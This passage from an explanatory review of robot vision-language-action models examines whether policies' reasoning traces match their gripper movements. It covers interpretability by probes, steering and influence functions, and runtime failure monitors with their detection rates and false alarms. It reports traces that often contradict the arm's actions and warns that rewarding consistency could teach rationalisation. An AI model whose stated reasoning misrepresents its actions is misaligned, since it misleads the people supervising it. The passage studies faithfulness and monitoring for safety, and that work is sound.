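| Gibberish | 90% |
| No trace | 91% |

None of the differences from the first row is statistically significant. The sample is too small to rule out a real effect of about ten points in either direction, but a trace that guided the arm should have done better than gibberish. The text had some influence, since the gripper command changed in 19% to 27% of the edited chunks, but gibberish changed it about as often as meaningful edits did.

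Karnik and colleagues also compared the policy's stated intentions with its gripper movements over 1,509 episodes. About four-fifths of the traces stated an intention to grasp or release something. In the chunk of actions that followed, the gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and moved by no more than two millimetres the remaining 76.1% of the time. Some of this stillness may be a matter of timing, because a model can write "grasp the pot" while the hand is still on its way. Movement in the opposite direction is harder to explain. After a stated intention to release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. Someone who read "release the pan" on such a robot's screen would therefore have no good reason to expect the hand to open.

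Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested the same policy and got a much more favourable result. Their ten simulated tasks all took place in one scene, so the image could not show which task the robot should do. With correct instructions, it succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. The researchers then put the wrong object into the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", and let the model reason from that. Success at the original task fell to 11.5%. When they kept the wrong instruction but supplied the trace that the model would have written under the right one, success rose to 59.3% and improved in all ten tasks.

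The two results are compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the policy could do the task without its trace, whereas in the experiment by Trinh and colleagues only the trace named the right object. The trace seems to matter when it contains something the policy can't get elsewhere. Even then, it did not fully override the instruction. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the undisturbed runs, but the gap was 38 points. On this evidence, which comes from one model in simulation, a trace is a better guide to which object the robot will go for than to when it will grip or let go.

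Some other models do act on their written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment with a policy called GraspVLA, in which the trace and the instruction named different tasks. The policy completed the trace's task in 94.2% of trials and the instruction's task in none. Karnik and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, also responds to its text. In one scene it approached a yellow left-turn arrow while its trace cited the green light for traffic going straight on. When the researchers substituted a correct trace, the planned path slowed towards a stop. They then added software that corrects faulty reasoning as the model writes it, using another AI model to judge what is correct. On 300 difficult simulated clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, although the change over all 888 clips was too small to rule out chance. With the same software, the share of DeepThinkVLA's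 statements about its grip that were correct rose from 69% to 90%, but its task success stayed between 78% and 79%.

However, accurate text and good driving don't always go together. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 pairs of traces from Alpamayo models before and after a round of training that rewarded better driving. The later version often predicted better paths even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

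Developers can train a model to make its reasoning consistent with its actions. *Mind to Hand* (2025), by the robotics company Astribot, presents a model for a two-armed mobile robot that received extra training for this purpose. DeepThinkVLA was also trained to tie its movements to its text, but it still did poorly in Karnik and colleagues' tests. Foutter and colleagues built a critic, named Pinocchio, that scores whether each step of a reasoning trace fits the scene, the previous step and the movement. A driving model rewarded for high scores was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model when rare events appeared in edited images. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce perfectly consistent traces while computing its actions another way. Rewarding consistency alone could therefore make a model better at rationalising.

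### Accounts composed after the event

Software that explains a failure afterwards works from recordings, so the policy doesn't need to have written anything. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) converted a robot's camera images, sounds and joint data into a written summary of events. A language model then checked whether each subgoal had succeeded, looked for the cause of the first failure, and passed its explanation to a planner that tried to repair the damage. *AHA* (Duan et al., 2024) trained a vision-language model on failures created by disturbing successful runs in simulation. The model outperformed GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model, by about 10% across several measures.

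Such accounts can be useful and accurate about events. They might show that the pan fell because the gripper had closed beside the handle. But they describe the robot from the outside, so they can't establish why the policy aimed there. Asking the robot's own model "why did you do that?" has a similar limit, because the model writes its answer as new text after the movement is over.

Current models also make mistakes about the events themselves. According to Google's figures, reported by Innovation Post, Gemini Robotics ER 2 was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment when an action should stop or is complete, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. It was worse at judging how far a task had progressed, picking the right one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, in 57.4% of cases. An error of a second matters little when a robot is folding a towel, but it may be too large to establish whether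 the arm started moving before or after the child came in.

A complete log gives engineers a better method because they can repeat the faithfulness test on the accident itself. They can replay the moment before the swing, change one thing at a time, and compare the resulting chunks. Foutter and colleagues used an image editor to create altered driving scenes for a similar purpose. For the kitchen, engineers could paint the child out of the camera images. If the arm still swings left, and does so just as often with other noise samples, the policy probably wasn't moving the pan because of her, whatever the trace contained. They should repeat the test with several versions of the edited image, since editing may leave marks that change the movement.

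### Signals of intent

A displayed path can be more reliable than a sentence because software can draw it directly from the action chunk that the motors are about to follow. But π0.7 switches to a newer chunk after half a second at most, so any path beyond that point is a forecast. Zawalski and colleagues trained a version of their model to write the next four gripper positions as well as the current one. This gave operators a rough picture of the predicted path, which the researchers described as an imperfect guide to the model's behaviour.

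People can use a display of a robot's planned path to predict collisions if the path is accurate. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen et al., 2017), 32 people judged whether a robot arm's planned motion would hit blocks on a table. A headset that overlaid the path on the real arm improved their accuracy by 16% and cut the time they needed by 62% compared with the next best display. That arm had a fixed plan, whereas a learned policy replaces its plan several times a second.

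A robot's motion can also reveal its goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that the movement people expect is not always the one that reveals the goal soonest. An arm reaching for one of two neighbouring cups makes its choice clear earlier if it curves away from the other cup. Policies that imitate remote operators are unlikely to learn to do this, because the operators weren't trying to make the robot's goal clear to anyone watching.

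Even a small child may notice a robot's lights and gaze, but these signals are only as reliable as their connection to the robot's policy. If separate software turns the robot's head towards whatever object the trace names, the gaze repeats any error in the trace. The EU's duty to communicate planned actions would be of little use if a robot met it with signals that don't match its movements.

### Do explanations help the people who read them?

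A robot's stated reasons can help untrained people find a fault. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed non-experts a robot that failed while picking up and placing objects in a home, and gave them different kinds of explanation. People identified the problem and its solution best when the explanation included the circumstances of the failure and the actions that led up to it. By this standard, "I could not lift the pan" would be less useful than "I found the pan and moved to it, but could not grip it because a lid covered the handle."

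An explanation can also make people more confident in a system without making them better at judging it. *A Tale of Two Explanations* (Edmonds et al., 2019) studied a robot that had learned to open medicine bottles. People trusted the robot more when they saw live displays of its internal decisions than when they read a written summary, but the explanations that raised trust most did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that did most to open the bottles. Outside robotics, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not the advice was right.

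This is a serious problem for reasoning traces, which are fluent even when they are wrong. An AI judge used by Karnik and colleagues rated about three in ten of DeepThinkVLA's uncorrected statements about its grip as false. A parent who sees ten sensible lines in a row may stop checking them against the arm. An experiment could test this by showing people some traces that match the robot's next movement and some that don't, and measuring how often they stop the robot in each case. This would be more useful than asking whether they find the explanations clear or reassuring, which wouldn't show whether they had stopped checking.

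## What can a robot model's internals and training data reveal?

Engineers can investigate why the arm swung left without relying on what the robot wrote. They can examine the numbers its network computed to produce the movement and look for the training demonstrations that made the movement likely. In the kitchen, the numbers might show whether the network represented the child at all, and the demonstrations might show who or what taught it to swing a pan that way.

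### Finding a concept in the activations

Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every patch of the image, word of the instruction and part of the upcoming movement. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy represents far more quantities than there are numbers in an activation, so each number mixes several quantities. Researchers therefore look for weighted combinations of the numbers, called directions, that rise and fall with one concept, such as "gripper open".

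A probe is a small formula that reads a chosen concept from an activation x:

estimate = Wᵀx + b

Engineers fit the weights W and the constant b to examples with known answers. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to four models, including OpenVLA and π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. On examples held back from the fitting, the probes explained 81% to 100% of the variation in the hand's position. Three of the four models receive the robot's joint positions as input, which makes this result less impressive. The probes were much worse at reading the movement the robot was about to make, which a supervisor would care about more, and they were about a third worse again at this on recordings from real robots than on simulated ones.

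A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Almost all the z values are zero for any one activation. Researchers then name each direction dᵢ by looking at the images and words that activate it. The rebuilt activation can look accurate and still lack something the model needs. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 movements of a chunk before rebuilding them. The rebuilt activations captured over 95% of the variation, but putting them back into the model cut task success from 89.9% to 3.3%.

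Both tools find correlations. A probe for "child present" might respond to toys on the floor instead, if toys and children usually appear together in the examples. It might also detect a signal in the network that has no effect on the arm. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), a study of language models, reports that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to find directions the model doesn't use. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the activation along the direction while the model runs, which is called steering, and see whether the behaviour changes as expected from the direction's label.

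### What happens when researchers change them

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes the first such attempt on large robot models, which worked with single neurons. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's running total, and multiplying that list by the model's vocabulary matrix shows which words the neuron makes more likely. The researchers collected neurons whose top words were variants of "slow", "fast", "up" or "low", and held them at a high value while the robot worked.

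In simulation, OpenVLA moved the hand 27.73% further on average with "fast" neurons switched on than with "slow" ones. Switching on "up" neurons in the later half of the layers moved the hand about twelve times as far as switching on those in the earlier half, though the results varied widely. The researchers also tested a related model, π0-FAST, on a real UR5 arm after training it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket. Some demonstrations used a low lift and others a high one, but they weren't labelled as such. Over ten runs, the "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts. Adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect, and switching on random neurons had very little.

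However, steering the "high" and "fast" neurons barely changed the robot's behaviour. In the speed test on the real arm, the arm always carried out the unsteered movements, so the test compared only the movements the model proposed. Three of the six neurons in the "slow" group had been chosen for the word "safe", so the test can't show that the concept "slow" caused the slowing.

Buurmeijer and colleagues steered with their probes instead. If a probe's reading ξ is above a permitted maximum, their method adds the smallest change that brings it down to the limit:

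u = (ξ_max − ξ) · W / ‖W‖²

This guarantees the probe's reading but not what the arm does, so they measured the behaviour of π0.5 with several methods, including that of Häon and colleagues.

| Desired behaviour | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grip a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
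| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The last three rows each come from 50 runs per method on a real arm. They are good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, and the mug task resembles the kitchen problem of picking up a pan by its handle. But a method that succeeds in all 50 runs could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%, and the robot still put a finger in the coffee in about a quarter of the runs. Clipping the motor commands also worked well for limiting how high the arm lifted things. Steering seems most useful for choices, such as where to grip, that are hard to write as a limit on movement.

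Steering can also change which object the robot goes for. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with a version whose features each have three dimensions, which can represent a position or the shape of a curve. Researchers told the robot to put one object in a basket, then edited the activation of the noun so that the robot would pick a different object. With about two of the three-dimensional features edited, the robot went for the other object in all 60 trials and finished the altered task in 93.3% of them. With ordinary autoencoders, the figures were 88.3% and 75%.

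Grant and colleagues doubt that the model has a concept of, say, a banana and looks for one. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into the model while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the path from the recorded task. Other models were less easily overridden (52.1% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5). On a real UR10e arm, the researchers moved the target block 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper closed at the old position, on the wrong block if one was there and otherwise on nothing.

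Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the policies replay movements tied to fixed coordinates, but the injection alone doesn't establish that. They overwrote late layers in the part of the network that generates movement, and if those layers already hold a nearly finished path, the arm will follow it however well earlier layers represented the scene. Their explanation does fit another result they cite, in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time after objects in familiar simulated tasks had been moved slightly. It also raises a problem for labelling features, because an object and its usual place go together in training, so a feature labelled "pan" might partly represent "the back left of the table".

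### Tracing a movement to its demonstrations

Engineers could measure what one demonstration contributed by deleting it, retraining the policy and comparing the results. Doing this for each of 150 demonstrations would mean retraining the policy 150 times. An influence function estimates each demonstration's contribution from the policy they already have. Agia uses one in CUPID, a method he and his colleagues first presented in *CUPID* (2025).

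The method first scores how much one moment in a demonstration, with situation s and action a, contributed to one action a′ that the robot took in situation s′:

I = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a)

The last term is the direction in which the demonstrated moment moves the model's parameters during training. H describes the curvature of the training error, and so how much the rest of the data limits that movement. The first term measures how the probability of the robot's action would change if the parameters moved. A positive I means that giving the moment more weight in training would have made the action more likely.

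These scores say nothing about whether the action was a good one. CUPID therefore runs the policy m times, sets R to +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, and adds up the scores for a whole demonstration ξ:

Ψ(ξ) = (1/m) Σ over runs (R/T) Σ I

T is the number of steps in a run, and the inner sum pairs every step of the run with every step of the demonstration. A demonstration gets a low score if training on it made the robot more likely to act as it did in failed runs. Engineers can remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations or add new high-scoring ones, then retrain.

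Agia tested this on a real robot arm, with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task and 25 runs to compute the scores. In one task the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and one-third showed it being picked up. Agia then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The policy always slid the bin, so it failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. Policies trained on the data CUPID selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

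In the spurious-cue case, the robot had to take a book from a shelf. It was supposed to pull the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top, and vertically if another book did. In the training data, horizontal pulls mostly happened in front of a white background. The policy learned to rely on the background, so in front of white it often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts. A rival method, which compares successful and failed runs, wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause of the failures. CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls in front of white, and removing low-scoring demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%.

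The researchers had planted this cue, so they knew what to look for. CUPID outputs a ranked list of recordings, and somebody still has to watch them and notice what they have in common. A slight tilt of the demonstrator's wrist might be harder to spot than a white background. Agia lists interpreting influential demonstrations as future work.

People's judgments of the recordings are a poor substitute for the scores. In simulated tasks with demonstrations graded by quality, another method selected higher-graded data than CUPID, but policies trained on that data performed no better and sometimes worse. Failures also don't always come from harmful demonstrations. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

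Activations can help with this search too. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes a feature in π0.5 that activates when the robot is recovering from a missed grasp. The researchers found the training moments that activated it and excluded them from learning, which removed 1.38% of the training signal. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The delay rose from about 3 to 13 seconds in their table, and from about 2 to 14 in their text, which reports fewer trials. Excluding the same amount of data chosen with an influence function raised the delay to only 5.7 seconds. The robot still completed the ordinary task in all 20 undisturbed trials. An engineer who cleaned up a dataset by deleting failed grasps could therefore remove the robot's habit of letting go and trying again, and ordinary tests might not reveal the loss.

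### Who could use this after the accident

| Person | From activations | From training data |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigator | Whether the network represented the child, and whether changing that signal changes the swing | Which demonstrations made the swing more likely |
| Engineer | A temporary correction, such as gripping pans by the handle | What to remove before training again |
| Live supervisor | A readout of a few tested concepts, or an alarm | Nothing while the robot is working |

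The action score I is more relevant to the investigator than CUPID's total because it concerns a single movement. But Agia's experiments validate totals over at least 25 runs, and a ranking for one swing could be much noisier. Influence scores also cover only existing demonstrations. If the robot swung the pan past the child because no recording showed a child near a table, no demonstration would stand out as the cause.

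Buurmeijer and colleagues measured only about 1% extra computing time for reading a probe and steering the model together, but storing every activation would be impractical. Suppose a model has 18 layers and processes 1,000 tokens, with 2,000 two-byte numbers for each token in each layer. One pass produces 72 MB, and 3.3 passes a second produce nearly 240 MB/s, about a hundred times the data rate allotted to recording the robot's cameras and joints. It makes more sense to log the model's exact inputs and noise and recompute the activations later. That requires the model's weights, which the owner of a robot that runs on a hosted model doesn't have.

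The second route is more demanding. Agia estimates that scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much computation as training the policy. The method also requires the policy's weights, its training data and 25 to 100 test runs with known outcomes, which for this accident would mean using a dummy or a simulator. *ATHENA* (2026) extends CUPID's scores to π0, a vision-language-action model. Agia used less computation by selecting data with a small policy and then training π0 on it. This improved π0, so it may suit an engineer, but an investigator needs to know which data influenced the policy that was moving the arm.

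### How far the results carry

Researchers have so far named few concepts in robot models. Grant and colleagues trained over 520 sparse autoencoders and found 79 concepts, all to do with motion, objects and space. None was about a danger such as "this could burn someone". Probes, which Buurmeijer and colleagues use, can target any concept for which engineers have labelled examples. This should work better for "child within reach", which people can label from video, than for the heat of a pan, which the cameras may not show.

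The tasks are also narrow. Most involve picking things up and putting them down, and the real-robot results usually come from 10 to 60 runs per condition. Grant and colleagues ran over 420,000 episodes, but nearly all were in simulation. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested two-armed or mobile robots, and the kitchen robot is both.

The hardest doubt to answer is whether these methods transfer between models and tasks. Häon and colleagues found that a neuron's meaning can shift between them, and their method made the wine-bottle grip worse when Buurmeijer and colleagues applied it to π0.5. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) cites earlier findings that further training on robot data can disrupt such directions. However, Buurmeijer and colleagues found readable directions in all four models they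 examined, so the approach may transfer even if the particular directions don't. They had to fit a new probe for each model, so a manufacturer that updates its model would have to fit and test its probes again before anyone relied on them.

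## Can software detect a failing robot in time?

A runtime monitor is software that tracks a working robot and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. An engineer can spend days studying the activations and demonstrations behind one arm movement, but a monitor has to detect a problem while the arm is still moving. In the kitchen, it might detect before the parent does that the gripper has closed beside the pan's handle.

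### How researchers judge a monitor

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, state the problem as follows. At time t, the monitor has a history τ_t of what the robot has observed and done so far. It turns this history into one number, the score s(τ_t), which is higher the less the run resembles a successful one. The alarm goes off the first time the score passes a threshold δ:

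T = the earliest t at which s(τ_t) > δ

If the score never passes the threshold δ, the monitor raises no alarm. Researchers measure how many failed runs the monitor misses, how many successful runs set off a false alarm, and how early the alarm comes. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms and fewer misses but more false alarms.

Studies in this area often report two measures, AUROC and balanced accuracy. Random guessing would get 0.5 on both. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't.

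Some scoring rules can make monitors look better than they are. A failure usually counts as caught if the alarm goes off at any point in a failed run, even after the robot has dropped a pan. Bhardwaj and colleagues average the detection time over caught failures only, so a monitor that catches only the early, obvious ones can look fast. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating a missed failure as detected at the end of the run.

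Detection speed also has to be judged alongside the false-alarm rate. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, an older method called Diff-DAgger gave the earliest warnings, on average 16% of the way through a failed run. Judging from its other scores, it also gave false alarms in about 93% of successful runs.

### Sentinel, step by step

Sentinel, a monitor that Agia and his colleagues built, looks for two kinds of failure. Either the robot behaves erratically, or it behaves consistently but doesn't make progress on its task, for example because it stalls or puts something in the wrong place.

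The check for erratic behaviour relies on the overlap between successive action chunks. A policy outputs h movements, carries out the first k, then outputs a new chunk, so both chunks cover the same h − k moments. If π0.7 carries out 25 of its 50 movements, the overlap is half a second. If the first chunk passes a glass on the left and the second passes it on the right, the two plans conflict during that half second.

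Because chunks start from random noise, two of them can differ by chance. The software therefore draws a whole batch of chunks each time and compares the two batches with a statistical distance D, which is near zero when the batches are alike. It adds up these distances over the run:

η_t = Σ D(π̄_ik, π̃_(i+1)k), for i = 0 to j − 1, where t = jk

Here π̄_ik is the distribution of the overlapping movements that the policy planned at step ik, and π̃_(i+1)k is the distribution for the same moments, planned k steps later. Adding up the distances lets the monitor detect slight but persistent jitter. However, the sum can only grow, so a robot that works correctly but slowly also approaches the threshold.

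For the second kind of failure, Sentinel sends the video so far to a vision-language model, along with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasons in writing and answers "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia considers this acceptable because a robot that is making no progress doesn't need urgent attention. That is true of a stalled arm, but this category also includes failures that are urgent, such as a robot smoothly setting a hot pan on the edge of the table, within a child's reach.

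Agia tested the monitor on simulated robots closing a box and on a real robot pushing a chair under a table.

| Monitor | Box: failures caught | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures caught | Chair: false alarms | Chair: mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o, video | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| GPT-4o, single image | 100% | 100% | – | – | – |
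| Sentinel (consistency and video) | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

GPT-4o classified every run as a failure when given a single image. Combining the two checks helped most with consistent failures. In simulated tests of these, the consistency check alone caught 44%, while Sentinel, which combines both checks, caught 93% with a false-alarm rate 7 percentage points higher. The chair figures come from ten failed and ten successful runs, and a monitor that catches 75% of failures on average would catch all ten about one time in 18.

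The box test also shows why a general-purpose robot needs more than a novelty detector. Monitors that compared the camera image with familiar ones raised a false alarm in every successful run with a box of unfamiliar size, while the consistency check raised none in 93% of those runs.

Agia trained a separate policy for each task. Later teams applied the consistency check to π0.5 and got much weaker results. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.48 in simulation and 0.45 on a real arm, no better than chance. Liu and colleagues found balanced accuracies between 0.55 and 0.72 on three real tasks. Neither team re-tested the video half of Sentinel, so these results are evidence against the consistency check but don't show how well the full system would work.

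### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Sentinel sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses scores from past successful runs to keep the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen level, as long as new runs resemble the old ones. Suppose engineers have scores from 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest. If a 20th successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run sets off a false alarm is 1 in 20.

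With M calibration runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest score. The method uses only the ranking of the scores, so it works even for a monitor whose inner workings nobody understands. Because Sentinel's sum never falls, a run that ends below the threshold was below it throughout, so the false-alarm guarantee covers the whole run.

Other monitors have scores that rise and fall, so they need a threshold that varies over time. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) use 30% of their calibration runs to find the average score at each moment and its typical spread. They use the other 70% to calculate how many spreads above the average to set the threshold so that a successful run stays below it from start to finish with the chosen probability.

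The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate engineers can guarantee. Agia calibrated the chair monitor on ten runs and aimed for 5% false alarms, but ten runs cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Combining monitors also weakens the guarantee, because two monitors that are each allowed a 5% rate can together reach 10% if either can raise the alarm.

The assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs is harder to satisfy in a home. Statisticians call runs exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Runs recorded in an empty test kitchen are not exchangeable with a run in which a child walks in, so the guarantee does not hold in a situation where the family needs the monitor. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only approximately for tasks missing from the calibration data, though they found that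 scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and new tasks.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee only limits false alarms and doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any failures. Agia notes that guaranteeing detection would require calibration on failed runs as well.

### Monitors that read the policy's internal features

Other monitors read the policy's activations while the robot works. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from successful and failed runs on several tasks. Activations from failed runs tend to cluster in one region, whatever the task. In one simulated run, the activations entered this "failure zone" after the robot dropped a pot.

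In simulated tests with three policies, the simpler version of the detector had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on tasks it had not. The best competing method reached 0.74 on the new tasks. Most of these tests used policies that engineers had already trained on the benchmark, so the tasks were new to the detector but not to the robot, whereas tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen could be new to both.

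Bhardwaj and colleagues need no failed runs. They fit a probe that estimates from the activations how much of the task remains. The label for each moment in a successful run of length T is 1 − t/T. At work, the monitor subtracts the share that should remain if the run takes the average time μ:

s = (remaining share according to the probe) − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose clearing a table takes 60 seconds on average. After 30 seconds, half the task should remain. If the probe reads 0.8, the score is 0.3 and the robot is well behind schedule.

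On 600 simulated runs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91 overall and 0.90 on tasks new to it. Bhardwaj and colleagues also set each monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate and tracked the share of failures it had caught as the runs progressed. One of the monitors was Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video.

| Monitor | Quarter of run | Half | Three-quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
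| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| *SAFE*, scoring each moment separately | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| *SAFE*, with memory of earlier moments | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, after extra training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Halfway through each run, every monitor had missed more than 60% of the runs that would fail. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because it is measured from the start of the run and in many runs nothing has gone wrong by then. By the end, the monitors had still missed 23% to 36% of failures.

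In tests on a real arm, with 20 runs for each of six tasks, the probe distinguished failed moments from normal ones with an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it hadn't been trained on. For probes trained on all six tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78, but their figures for the individual tasks average 0.72. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 when trained on that task and 0.84 when trained without it. With so few runs, the figures for single tasks are probably too noisy to rely on.

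Park and colleagues try to locate the moment when a run goes wrong. Their training data label each run only as a success or a failure, and treating the whole of a failed run as bad would penalise the many good movements before the mistake. They instead train a failure score to peak higher in failed runs than in successful ones. Their method then takes the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure, and trains the average score to be higher after that point and lower before it. In simulated runs of OpenVLA, this point came 42% of the way through on average. An AI model that labelled the videos put the start of the failure at 40%.

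In simulation, the detector's balanced accuracy on new tasks ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, depending on the policy. On a real xArm 6 robot, it was 0.91 for new tasks in the CUBE set and 0.97 for those in the KITCHEN set. Judging by the KITCHEN figures, alarms there came about a fifth of the way through failed runs. These results are averages over permitted false-alarm rates of 15% to 25%, compared with 5% for Sentinel. However, the actual rate in KITCHEN must have been below 6% for balanced accuracy to reach 0.97.

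The ranking of these monitors is less certain than the individual papers suggest, because each team ran its rivals' methods itself and usually found its own ahead. On new real-robot tasks, the simpler version of *SAFE* had balanced accuracies of 0.80 and 0.88 when Park and colleagues tested it, but an AUROC of only 0.60 when Bhardwaj and colleagues did.

### Predicting the next movement's effect, and learning from few labels

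Most monitors react to what has already happened, but Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, also estimates what the next chunk of actions will do. One network rates the current camera images for signs of failure. A second predicts how the first network's internal summary of the scene will look after the robot carries out the proposed chunk, and the software rates that prediction in the same way. If either rating passes its threshold, the alarm goes off. In principle, this could give a warning before the gripper tips the pan.

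The prediction depends on the proposed movements. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with a chunk from another run of the same task, the second network's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The whole monitor's balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 across four simulated settings. Its published scores imply that it caught about 78% of failures and falsely alarmed on 18% of successful runs. In two of the settings, the false alarm rate reached 27% to 29%. The permitted rate averaged 15% for each network, but either network could raise the alarm, so a combined rate this high is to be expected.

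On a real robot, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. The monitor recorded its alarms without stopping the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the alarms came early enough to prevent a failure.

Labelling is another obstacle, since somebody has to watch recordings and mark what went wrong. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) train a model on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then on a small labelled set. The model needs only the camera footage and the instruction, so a customer could use it without access to the policy. With 52 labelled runs, it identified the current stage of the task correctly 93% of the time but was poor at detecting failures. Its average precision on failures, a measure of how well it ranks failed moments above normal ones, was 46%, rising to 72% with 100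 labelled runs. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, given a few examples and no further training, scored 33%.

Ajith and colleagues also used the alarms to change what the robot did. In 40 trials, a real two-armed robot packed reels into a box. The monitor caught 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them by running a routine that engineers had prepared. There were no false triggers, though 40 trials can't rule out a false-trigger rate of about 7%. The monitor had been trained on this task, so the result shows what is possible in a workplace with a fixed set of jobs.

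| Monitor | Real-robot test | Tasks new to the monitor | Extra time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (Agia) | One task, 20 runs | Not tested | About 160 ms, plus 14 s for video |
| *SAFE* | Yes | Yes | 0.1–0.2 ms |
| Progress probe (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | Six tasks, 120 runs | Yes, simulated and real | 0.03 ms |
| Hide-and-Seek (Park and colleagues) | Two sets of tasks | Yes, simulated and real | 1 ms |
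| ReAP (Liu and colleagues) | Three tasks | Not in the main experiments | 14 ms |
| RoboMonitor (Ajith and colleagues) | One task, 40 trials | Not tested | 180–200 ms |

The times come from different processors, but all except the video check's are much shorter than the 0.6 seconds that π0.7 may need to respond to a child. Most of the delay in detecting a failure comes from waiting for it to show in the data.

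### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks and fails at 2% of them, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures but also raises false alarms on 5% of the successful runs.

- True alarms: 20 failures × 90% = 18
- False alarms: 980 successes × 5% = 49

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real. In general, if p is the share of tasks that fail, c the share of failures caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

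pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

This problem doesn't show up in published tests because so many of the test runs fail. Half of the runs in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests were failures, and at that rate 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Figure's robot failed 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes, where about 93% of the alarms would be correct. As robots fail less often, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the monitor works just as well.

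In simulation, the progress probe caught 64% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of successful tasks. At those rates, the share of real alarms in the 1,000 tasks falls to 21%. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the monitor in the example could raise false alarms on at most two of the 980 successful tasks, or 0.2%. To guarantee that rate with conformal prediction, engineers would need about 490 successful calibration runs, all from conditions like those in the home.

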